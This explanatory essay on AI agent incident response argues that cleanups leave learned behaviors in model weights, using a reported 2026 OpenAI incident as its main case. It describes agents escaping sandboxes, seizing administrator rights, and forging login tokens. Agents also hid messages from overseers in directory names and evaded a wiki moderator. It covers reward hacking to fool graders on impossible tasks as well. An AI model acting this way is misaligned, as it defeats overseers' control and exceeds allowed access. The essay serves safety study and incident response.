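# Why deleting an AI agent's files, credentials and outputs does not remove a learned behavior

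## The parts of an AI agent and what a cleanup can reach

OpenAI's AI agents had broken into an internal server and used it as a message board. OpenAI rebuilt the server and brought it back online on July 6, 2026. By July 8, agents had set up a new message board on it.

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, opening web pages and writing files. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA for companies that train or test advanced agents, similarly defines an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. Most cleanup work deals with the software and whatever the agent left behind. A behavior learned in training is stored in the model, so it can come back even if every step of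 the cleanup worked.

### One coding agent, one task

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the internal model to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's own instructions tell entrants to open a pull request (a public proposal to change shared code) on GitHub. The model found an improvement to the training method. It then spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and opened the pull request.

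The model itself is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model turns the text it receives into the text it produces. In an evaluation like this one, they do not change while the agent works.

An agent's policy is the mapping, set by its weights, from what it observes to what it does next. The mapping gives probabilities for actions, so two runs from the same starting point can differ. Earlier models on the speedrun also encountered the sandbox, but they gave up on the pull request. The task was the same, so the difference most likely came from the policy, though OpenAI does not describe a controlled comparison.

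The context is the text the model reads during a run: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the task, and the result of each command so far. In the speedrun, the context held two conflicting instructions, and the model followed the wrong one. Many agents also have a memory, notes that the scaffolding saves from one run and loads into the context of a later one. Agents can also improvise a memory. OpenAI found cases in training where agents wrote notes into shared infrastructure, often as a kind of external memory, and other agents then came across them.

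An agent's context, memory and any shared files within reach make up its state, the stored information it can read at a given moment. The state is the input to the policy and does not include the weights.

Tools are the programs an agent can call. In the research environment where the message board appeared, these included a command shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. The agent used them inside a container, a walled-off computing environment that OpenAI created separately for each run. The containers installed software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted as a shared service, so that they did not have to contact the public internet. The agents accessed it with a credential, a digital key that many workloads shared by design.

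The last part is the agent's outputs, in this case the pull request and the code inside it. From here on, "artifact" means anything an agent leaves outside its weights: files, messages, accounts, credentials, running processes and outputs.

### What outlasts the run, and what the copies share

When a run ends, its container and context are normally deleted. Logs may survive, but the next agent does not read them unless someone gives it access. Anything the agent wrote to a shared service stays there, any account it created still works, and any key it copied works until someone revokes it. Outputs can also spread beyond what the operator can track. OpenAI closed the speedrun pull request quickly, but other entrants had already seen it. Six successive record submissions cite it, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had read the pull request and built on it.

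The weights also outlast the run, and they are what copies of an agent share most completely. Companies run many copies of one model in parallel. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, spread over several models, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox. But they all installed packages through the same Artifactory server, which did not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could notice one another there. Roughly 1,200 of them then used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

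A note in a container reaches only the agent there, while any agent that looks can find a note on the shared server. A change to the weights affects every copy that runs on them, including copies started next month on a clean machine. Copies can still behave differently. The twelve hundred agents were a small fraction of the tens of thousands, and those that looked for a way to cheat usually had an exercise that was impossible to solve as set. The others may have had much the same disposition but never met the conditions that bring it out.

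### How an episode gets into the weights

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task (an episode), a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. In the simplest version, the adjustment for each action is proportional to (R − b) · ∇ log π(a | o), where R is the attempt's score and b is a typical score to compare it with. The term π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to action a after observation o, and ∇ log π(a | o) is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that probability. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the agent earned its score as the designers intended. OpenAI describes a training episode in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program, though it could send test inputs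 to the hidden original and compare the results. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the original was stored, accessed the program, and copied it into its answer. The attempt earned a positive reward, and training reinforced the behavior. Deleting every file from that episode would not undo the change to the weights, so the next agent would still start with it.

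A single training update is small, so one odd episode would normally make little difference. The concern is behavior that is rewarded repeatedly. When OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning, it found that this kind of cheating had become more frequent over the training runs that contributed to the July incident.

It therefore matters whether an episode happened during training. Misconduct in an evaluation or a customer's session leaves artifacts but doesn't change the policy, because nobody is updating the weights, unless a developer later uses the transcripts as training data. The misconduct may still result from how earlier training shaped the policy.

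Developers also save copies of the weights during training. Each copy, called a checkpoint, holds the policy as it stood at that point. "The model" is therefore often a family of files in several places, and people can lose track of some of them. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the incident and locked the weights away. On July 29 they shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

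### The usual steps of incident response

Computer security has a standard routine for cleaning up after an incident, and responders to an agent incident will mostly start from it. The current US reference is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It groups the work under Detect, Respond and Recover, with containment and eradication as parts of Respond.

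Detection means finding signs of a possible attack and analyzing them until it is clear whether an incident has occurred. Containment means stopping the incident from spreading, for instance by quarantining malicious software or halting an infected container. Eradication means removing the intruder's footholds and ways in by deleting the malicious software, disabling the accounts the intruder took over and fixing the vulnerabilities. Recovery means returning systems to normal operation by rebuilding them or restoring them from clean backups, installing patches and changing passwords. Nelson and colleagues add that it may be necessary to replace the hardware after an attack by a highly sophisticated intruder whose methods are only partly known.

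That last measure is about as thorough as a conventional cleanup gets. For a misbehaving agent it could change nothing that matters, because the operator would load the same weights onto the new machines. The routine took shape around an adversary who comes in from outside and has to leave something behind in order to return. (Nelson and colleagues do also tell responders to look for underlying root causes, and a responder could well count a trained policy as one. Their examples of eradication and recovery just don't include it.)

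NIST has recognized that there may be a gap. At a May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon (*AI Incident Management*, 2026) separated attacks on AI systems from harms that arise through a system's misuse or malfunction. They classed reward hacking, which means earning reward by a route the designers did not intend, as a malfunction. They also asked whether the incident response cycle in the 2025 guidance was sufficient. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, lists an update of the guidance as future work.

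The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA on advanced AI systems addresses part of the problem. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The agencies note that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. They recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, which keeps one run's leftovers away from the next. They also recommend mapping the ways an agent could persist, with particular attention to channels for copying model weights. This mapping covers copies that escape, but a learned behavior can also persist in the official copy that the operator intends to restart.

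### What each cleanup action changes

The table sets seven common actions against the parts named above.

| Cleanup action | Part it changes | What it leaves in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete files | Stored artifacts, and so the state that later runs can read | Weights, accounts, credentials, copies held elsewhere |
| Revoke credentials | Access to tools and services | Weights, stored files, any access that does not need those credentials |
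| Rebuild a server | One shared service, with its files, accounts and running processes | Weights, other services, any flaw that the rebuilt version still has |
| Reset memory | Notes that would load into later contexts | Weights, notes the agent saved somewhere else |
| Change the prompt | The context at the start of each run | Weights, and so the policy, which now receives different input |
| Retrain | Weights, and through them the policy | Artifacts, older checkpoints, possibly much of the behavior |
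| Replace the weights | The whole policy, exchanged for that of another model or checkpoint | Artifacts, any other copy of the old weights |

Only the last two rows involve the policy. Cleaning up the first four can still help. Removing a stolen key may leave an agent unable to do harm whatever its policy, and deleting a stored note will stop a behavior that depended on it. OpenAI began with these four rows when it responded to the wider incident on July 20. In the first hours, its staff shut down six groups of containers that the models had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had carried messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had made. They also started a full rebuild of the compromised cluster. OpenAI turned to the weights on July 25, when it stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of the models derived from it.

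The prompt row is easy to misread because a new prompt can change a model's conduct enormously. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and scaffolding. Because both changed at once, the prompt may not account for the whole drop. Neither is in the weights, so someone who runs the same model with the old, lighter prompt should expect something like the old rate. This is why such an improvement counts as masking, which prevents a disposition from showing but leaves it in place.

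Retraining changes the weights, but how much of a given behavior it removes has to be measured. After the speedrun and similar episodes, OpenAI paused access to its long-running model and trained it to retain its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that watches each whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after limited access resumed. This is a decent result for the system as a whole but weaker evidence about the policy, because the model still attempted misaligned actions in the replays and OpenAI gives no before-and-after rate for the retraining alone.

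Replacing the weights is the most complete of the seven, provided the new weights don't already contain the behavior. An earlier checkpoint of the same model may not be early enough. If the behavior grew gradually during training, checkpoints saved before anyone noticed it will already contain some of it.

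## The OpenAI message board that was wiped and rebuilt in July 2026

OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for each other in May 2026, about two months before the company rebuilt the server. The first agents to do so were in training. The rebuild erased the notes but did not alter any model's weights, so the episode is a rough test of whether the board returned through stored persistence, in which something left behind carries the behavior, or regeneration, in which the policy produces it again from a clean start.

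### From the first note to the outage

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident with a table of logged events, with times in UTC. The first entry is for April 20, when agents first wrote a file of their own to Artifactory, the shared package server. OpenAI's narrative begins on May 8, with an agent in a training run that had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent repeatedly tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but incidentally wrote a file there.

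On May 12, another agent in training needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI's table lists this as the first post on the message board. A day later, other agents probing Artifactory found notes like this one and started adding their own. The credential they all shared for installing packages also let them write files, so they did not have to break into anything.

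By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. By June 17, agents were also exchanging messages on a second Artifactory server.

On June 26, agents working on the ExploitGym hacking exercises found another flaw and used it to give themselves administrator rights. Over the following days, they created accounts, installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server, and shared credentials and results on the board. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning in its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Heavy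 agent activity continued for another week and took the server down late on July 4.

### What the cleanup removed and what it left

Another alert on July 5 sent responders to the failed server, where they found an unauthorized account, unfamiliar repositories, the agents' add-ons and changed settings. It looked like the work of an intruder with administrator rights. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage for investigators and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on July 6. Wijk and colleagues describe it as a freshly initialized instance, and OpenAI attested to them that the switch erased every message on the board.

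The cleanup removed or closed off:

- the messages and files on the old server, and the accounts, repositories and add-ons that agents had created there
- the shared credential, which OpenAI took out of new research workloads
- the route by which agents had made themselves administrators
- some of the kinds of request that agents could send to Artifactory

It left in place:

- the models' weights, and so their policies
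- Artifactory's role as a single server that supposedly separate agents all used
- other flaws in Artifactory that OpenAI did not yet know about
- the ExploitGym exercises, including the impossible ones, and the very large amounts of reasoning that OpenAI allowed for them

OpenAI does not say whether it wiped the second Artifactory server. It also describes no steps in early July against material that agents had put on outside services. In May, for example, agents in an unrelated workload had set up a repository and a relay program on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

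As a repair of a compromised server, this was reasonable, and at first it seemed to work. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. OpenAI reported the administrator flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

Responders wiped the message board incidentally while fixing a server that had crashed and that someone had taken over. The messages disappeared with the rest of the old installation. Some staff had seen the board in May, and the on-call responders had identified it on June 27. But according to OpenAI, the detection and response leaders in charge of the cleanup did not know at the time that the board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant.

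So nobody tried to remove the behavior in July, and its return does not count as a failed attempt. The case is a natural experiment, in which an event changed one factor, the stored messages, without anyone having designed it as a test. It is messy because OpenAI changed credentials and server settings at the same time. OpenAI also does not say whether the agents of late June and those of July ran on exactly the same checkpoint.

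### Two new boards in one day

Wijk and colleagues found that the earliest identifiable agent among those that later used the new message board started at about 21:00 on July 7. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server at 00:06 on July 8. The first write to the new board in OpenAI's log was at 16:01 that day, when the server had been online for less than 63 hours.

Agents on the new board put their messages in the names of directories, rather than in files as earlier agents had, and any agent that listed the server's contents could read them.

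Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main board. They concluded that agents had started two boards on July 8. Some agents were exchanging messages on the first by 17:00. At about 23:00, another agent with no information about the first board started the second, which soon became much more popular.

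The founder's transcript shows how it came to do this. The agent began by searching Artifactory for leaked code that might help it cheat, and noticed that it could create directories. Seven hours later it had concluded that its exercise was impossible, because the bug it was supposed to exploit could never reveal the secret it had to retrieve. By then it had also noticed that many other agents were using the same server. "Could communicate via cache names!" it reasoned, and it posted a request for ideas. (OpenAI's 16:01 entry could refer to either board. It matches the founding of the earlier one, but it also falls about seven hours before the second founder's first message, when that agent was creating test directories.)

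Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 700 of the board's roughly 1,200 users had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They were mostly trying to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

These figures show how quickly a board grows once it exists. They are poor evidence of regeneration, because nearly all of the 1,200 agents were drawn in by an existing artifact, a board that another agent had started. Only the foundings show agents producing a board without one, and there are two known foundings after the wipe.

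The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale within the board. On July 9, an agent created a personal mailbox, a directory where others could leave it messages, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, after the top level of the board became too crowded, a different agent created one too, apparently independently. This mailbox did receive messages, and the practice spread. At least one later agent explicitly copied an existing mailbox. So a behavior can become very common even if agents rarely invent it themselves.

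A learned behavior can also be rare in any one agent and still be close to certain to appear in a large enough experiment. Suppose an agent on an empty server has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board during its run. Among 20,000 such agents, the probability that at least one starts a board is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000, or about 86%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that week, so a board could reappear within a day even if testing a hundred agents one by one would probably have turned up nothing.

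### Was the start clean?

If nothing stored carried the board across the rebuild, then the policy produced it again, almost by definition. This explanation holds only if the July agents didn't get the idea from something that survived the wipe.

The evidence that the new board was not a leftover from the old one is fairly good. OpenAI had replaced the server's contents, and the new messages took a different form from the old ones. The agent that founded the main board developed the idea over several hours, and its reasoning contains no sign that it was following instructions. Agents that found the board reacted as if they had not known about it. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one of them reasoned. However, the only evidence for the erasure is OpenAI's word, and the second server might still have held messages. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the remediation. Still,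 a leftover would have had to influence two founders, one of which did not know about the other's board a few hours after it appeared.

The change in the form of the messages could also have been a response to the cleanup. OpenAI had restricted the requests that agents could make, so the old method may no longer have worked. That would fit regeneration, since an agent with the same goal would look for another route if one was blocked. But the contrast between files and directory names is not so sharp, because agents had been trying several places to write. A transcript from June 26 shows an agent discovering a board in another part of Artifactory, the descriptive fields attached to stored items.

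### What training had already put into the weights

The July agents could not read the old board's messages, but the board may still have influenced them through training. OpenAI states that it trained the internal model behind most of the incident while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. If using the board helped an agent score well in training, training would have reinforced that behavior.

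The model could have learned something specific, such as that Artifactory has a message board on it, or a general habit of probing shared services and looking for other agents when it gets stuck. The surprise in the transcripts and the founder's slow route to the idea both make the habit more likely, because a model that remembered the board would probably have gone looking for it. This evidence is not decisive, since a model's written reasoning does not reveal everything that influences its actions.

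OpenAI's review of past training runs provides more direct evidence of the habit. The models had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, particularly when the tools or internet access they expected did not work. In one case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site that gave it no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had far more privileges than it needed, and used them to change the time. It received a positive reward. OpenAI found that the rate of such probing rose during one of the runs that contributed to the internal model.

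OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents used improvised channels when that tool was switched off, and training reinforced this behavior too. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly flat during the run that OpenAI examined, but more serious cases, such as passing other agents data they were not supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI concludes that the reinforcement of improvised channels likely made it easier for agents to think of using Artifactory as a message board.

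"Likely" seems about right, because the trends come from OpenAI's own retrospective reading of the models' reasoning, and a rise during training can have more than one cause. From mid-May onward, agents in training that had access to Artifactory also had a growing board to discover. They may have shared more because there was more to join, so some of the increase could reflect their state and not their policy. Whatever prompted the sharing, training favored it once an attempt that included it earned a high score.

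The May agents had no earlier board to inherit, yet one of them thought of leaving a note for agents it had never encountered. OpenAI believes that improvised communication began as a generalization from the official collaboration tool, with models learning that working with other agents is useful and then trying it where no tool was provided. If that is right, the ability to invent a board came before the first board. The May case makes it more believable that a policy could produce a board from nothing in July, but less clear that training alongside the first board was necessary. The July agents might have started a new one without that training, perhaps after a longer wait.

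### The conditions that stayed the same

A skeptic could accept all of this and still say that the agents' learned policy is the less interesting part of the explanation, because OpenAI put its agents back on a shared server with the same exercises and got the same result.

Wijk and colleagues note that the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough to create directories on the shared package server. The cleanup had therefore removed the shared credential but not the agents' ability to leave notes. A board of this kind needed a shared server, so giving each agent its own package server would have prevented this one.

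The remaining software flaws explain how agents got onto the internet and eventually into Hugging Face, but not the message board. In both May and July, the board could exist without any flaw because it required only a place where one agent could write and others could read.

Impossible tasks were probably the most important trigger. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 exercises, or 22%, but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board came from that group. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there: (0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47. This is partly because agents that have finished their exercise have little reason to ask for help. But the agents that founded the board fit the pattern too. The agent that left the first note in May could not reach the file it needed, and the agent that started the main board in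 July had just concluded that its bug was useless.

Agents that could work longer were also more likely to probe their sandboxes and end up on the board. OpenAI let some agents reason far more than its public products allow, to measure what the models could do at their best. An agent with a small reasoning budget might have run out before it thought to probe. The agent that founded the main board took seven hours to get from its first directory to its first message.

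Behavior depends on both the policy and what the agent encounters, so these conditions do not compete with the policy as an explanation. A condition's importance depends on how much the outcome would have changed if OpenAI had altered it and kept the rest. If OpenAI had removed the 198 unsolved exercises, the July board would probably have been much smaller, and there might not have been one. But this would only have masked the behavior, because the same weights, given another impossible task and another shared service, would still have had whatever disposition they had before.

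The evidence lacks a comparison between policies. Someone would have to run an earlier checkpoint, or a model without this training history, on the same rebuilt server with the same exercises and budgets, and count how often a board appeared. Wijk and colleagues could not query the internal model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how training had produced the behavior.

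About 95% of the agents in the attack reportedly ran on the internal model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. The two models may have behaved very differently under similar conditions, or OpenAI may just have launched many more agents on the internal model. Without the number of runs for each model, we can't calculate how often its agents joined the attack. The percentages do show that a second model, with a different purpose, would join a board once one existed.

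### Boards on public wikis and in British government tests

In September 2026, four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, reported that OpenAI's agents had also been using a public website. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, sets out their timeline. Agents made test edits on one wiki on May 11 and began posting links on DSEWiki, a dormant wiki for German software developers, on May 24. A moderator cleaned up the pages on June 2. Activity surged on June 16, and agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. It stopped on June 22, except for a last burst on July 1 and 2. An Ars Technica article, *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, reports that the agents posted using 3,700 names they had given themselves.

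Willison describes the agents as models that OpenAI was training, apparently on some kind of web research benchmark, but does not say which models. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers believe these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had authorized the message board agents to use the web. They could read pages but were not supposed to post. Their tasks also seem to have been different from those of the Hugging Face group. Their messages suggest that they were short of time, and they left each other answers to finish before a deadline.

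Agents in a different setting, with a different sort of task, also found a place to leave notes for each other. They began posting on wikis in May, the same month the first message board on Artifactory began. Neither Artifactory's design nor ExploitGym's impossible exercises can therefore fully explain the behavior seen in July. The wiki posts are weaker as independent evidence about training, because the two groups of agents may have come from related models that had both learned to use the official collaboration tool.

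The wiki also returned after a cleanup, but we can learn less from that than from the July return. Nobody reset the whole site, so agents may simply have found pages that survived. Later, on June 19, agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began making backup copies with names that started with "ZZZ" so that some stored pages would survive.

How so many agents found the same obscure wiki remains unexplained. Willison guesses that reinforcement learning may have built knowledge of the site into the model's weights, so that new agents could find it from the start, and he asked OpenAI to confirm this. If he is right, the model learned the address of an artifact, a kind of memory that the Artifactory transcripts gave little sign of.

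Reports of other sites followed within days. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds were only a handful of posts. Much of the material had no independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company. By September 10, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. These smaller finds so far add little evidence about what survives a cleanup.

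The tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, are more informative because they involved another developer's model. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on a hacking challenge, with internet access deliberately switched on. Between July 25 and 28, one agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, which later agents found and used. The law firm Steptoe notes that AISI calls the shared GitHub repository a "message board" and that most of the runs involved used Anthropic's Mythos 5.

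AISI's figures come closer than OpenAI's to a comparison between policies. AISI found unsanctioned actions of all kinds, not just messages to other agents, in 10 runs. These were 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. All the models had the same kind of challenge and the same open internet access, which suggests that the policy made a real difference. But the runs were not independent, because much of the activity grew out of what a single agent had started. Some prompts were also faulty and led agents to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution, and AISI does not say how those prompts were spread across the models. AISI reports that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so an apparently impossible task is not the only trigger.

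In the British case, the later agents were reading what an earlier one had left. AISI stopped the evaluations within an hour of discovering the activity and then worked with GitHub to remove the leftovers. It reports no later run in which a new board could have appeared, so the case doesn't show whether a board comes back after a wipe.

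## Why a learned disposition survives the removal of its traces

The July board is one case on one server, and responders need to know when to expect the same thing elsewhere. The general argument has four steps:

1. What an agent does depends on its policy, its state and its surroundings (its tasks, tools, servers and safeguards, and any other agents).
2. A cleanup changes the agent's state and its access. It does not change the policy.
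3. From a clean start, in situations the agent will meet again, the policy still gives the behavior a real probability.
4. So responders should expect the behavior to return.

The first two steps are mostly bookkeeping. Write the policy as π(a | h), the probability that the agent takes action a after history h, where the history is everything it has read and done so far in the run. Write the surroundings as E(o | h, a), the probability that the agent then observes o. A run alternates between the two, so any particular run has the probability

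π(a₁ | h₁) · E(o₂ | h₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · E(o₃ | h₂, a₂) · …

The probability of a behavior is the sum of these products over every run that contains it. Deleting a note that loads at the start of a run changes h₁. Deleting a file that the agent might have found later, or blocking a type of request, changes E. None of these interventions changes the function π, which depends only on the weights.

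A cleanup can succeed by changing E alone. If a server accepts no writes, the product is zero for every run in which an agent writes to it. But this rules out only one route, and the sum also includes the others. In July, OpenAI restricted what agents could send to its package server, and the agents put their messages in directory names.

The third step is an empirical claim, and the conclusion fails wherever that claim is false. An agent may have misbehaved only because it was following instructions in a stored file. The situation that prompted the behavior may never come up again, or the behavior may have been so unlikely that it would not recur in any realistic number of runs. In any of these cases, deleting the traces could be a complete fix.

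For OpenAI's agents, the evidence favors the third step. The agent that left the first note in May had no board to copy, and in July agents started two boards on a server that OpenAI had just rebuilt. Several researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create various improvised message boards since at least May, though this is an impression from people close to the work, not a measured rate.

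The rate matters because the same policy can give very different probabilities after different histories. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began. More than 90% of them soon joined in, if only briefly. Starting a board on an empty server was far rarer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter companion to its technical report, quotes agents that read about the attack and refused to help: "clearly unethical. We won't." It also quotes reasoning from May 12, the day of the first note, in which an agent considered asking other agents for a file but thought it would "likely" not work. In another run from the same point, the agent might have dropped the idea.

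A learned behavior can also continue when it brings no reward. OpenAI found that most agents kept attacking Hugging Face, sometimes for days, after they had already obtained the correct answer to their exercise by cheating. The agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores. An evaluation doesn't adjust the weights when an action turns out to be useless, so a responder can't assume that a behavior will stop because it is no longer rewarded.

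### Many runs, one founder

The earlier figure of 86%, for 20,000 agents that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a board, treats their runs as independent. Its inputs are illustrative, since nobody has published the real chance, and other values give very different answers:

| Chance that one run starts a board | At least one board in 100 clean runs | At least one board in 20,000 clean runs |
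| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 2% |

When the chance per run (p) is small, the result is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), where N is the number of runs and Np is the expected number of founders. In the 86% case, Np is 2. (There were two known foundings in July, but the match means nothing because the inputs are invented.)

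The chance of starting a board can vary between runs, since for small chances only their total matters. Suppose that only agents with unsolved exercises start boards, and that they make up 22% of the 20,000 runs. Each of them would need a chance of about 1 in 2,200 to give the same two expected founders, and dropping the unsolved exercises would reduce that number to zero. But if agents with other exercises accounted for a fifth of the two expected founders, dropping the unsolved exercises would still leave 0.4 expected founders and a 33% chance of a new board.

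Independence between runs is a stronger assumption. All the copies share one set of weights and often one server, so whatever stops one copy may stop all of them. A responder may also not know whether a cleanup has closed every route. If there is a 50% chance that it has, and otherwise each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a new board, the probability of at least one new board in 20,000 runs is 43%. That is half the 86% it would be if a route were certain to remain open.

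A board needs only one founder because other agents can join without thinking of the idea themselves. Suppose that, of 20,000 agents, 2 would start a board on their own and 6% would join one that already existed. The number misbehaving would rise from 2 to about 1,200 once agents could join, which is roughly the size of the main July board. (OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents, so the real joining rate could have been well below 6%.) Tests of isolated copies would then understate the crowd's rate of misbehavior by a factor of 600, and using the crowd's rate to estimate that of an isolated copy would overstate it by the same factor.

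### Crossing the policy with the state

To separate what the policy contributed from what the leftovers contributed, a developer can vary both. One set of runs uses the old policy and another uses a replacement, and each set runs once with the old state and once with a clean one. The tasks, tools, permissions and reasoning budgets stay the same throughout. This gives four combinations:

| Combination | If the behavior appears | If it does not |
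| --- | --- | --- |
| Old policy, old state | The reconstruction captures enough of the incident to be useful | The reconstruction lacks something important, or there were too few runs |
| Old policy, clean state | The policy regenerates the behavior without any leftovers | The behavior probably needed the leftovers, so deleting them may be enough |
| Replacement policy, old state | The leftovers may carry the behavior to a different policy | The leftovers probably matter only to a policy disposed to use them |
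| Replacement policy, clean state | The surroundings draw the behavior out of both policies, or the replacement has learned it too | Replacing the weights probably works in these surroundings |

Investigators should compare rates, because regeneration and stored persistence can occur together. If the old policy starts a board in 1 run in 10,000 from a clean state but joins an existing one in 6 runs in 100, both are occurring, and a cleanup that addresses only one is incomplete. Detecting the lower rate also takes thousands of runs.

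The July rebuild roughly shows what happens when the old policy runs in a clean state, though OpenAI changed the agents' access at the same time. A later episode comes close to testing a replacement policy in an old state. OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents running on a different internal model searched parts of the package server's cache that were readable without a login. They found an encrypted signing key, the material to decrypt it and code for forging login tokens, all left over from earlier agents' activity. They used these to make a new administrator token, which the server accepted.

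Here the artifacts carried administrator access from one model's agents to another's. The second model may have been just as disposed to break in and used that access only because it was the easiest way, so it might have misbehaved even with an empty cache. Only runs of the second model from a clean state could settle this, and OpenAI reports none.

The choice of replacement model also matters. Earlier checkpoints may share the behavior, and a much weaker model might never start a board because it can't work out how, which would be weak evidence about its inclinations. The best comparison is probably a model of similar ability with a different training history.

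Running the old policy also requires the old weights. Locking away the main model made sense as containment, but nobody can fill in the top half of the table for that model while it stays locked.

### Fragile glasses, finks and masks

Philosophers use the term "disposition" for a tendency that can be real without showing. Their standard example is a glass that is fragile even though nobody ever strikes it. Gilbert Ryle, in 1949, was among those who explained dispositions with a simple conditional. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. A fragile glass is one that would break if struck.

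This appeals to responders because it suggests a test, which is to recreate the condition and see whether the agent misbehaves. But an agent that passes may still be disposed to misbehave. In two well-known kinds of counterexample, something is disposed to do M but wouldn't do it when the condition is met.

In 1994, C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device, the "electro-fink", that makes the wire dead the moment a conductor touches it. The wire is live, meaning it is disposed to conduct when touched, but it would not conduct if something touched it. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), noted that a slightly slower version of the device is no more exotic than a circuit breaker. He called a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it.

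Lewis kept the conditional but added what he called a causal basis. This is a property of the glass, such as its microscopic structure, that would combine with the blow to break it. A glass is fragile if it has such a property and would break if struck, provided it kept that property for long enough. The causal basis of a trained agent's learned disposition is in its weights.

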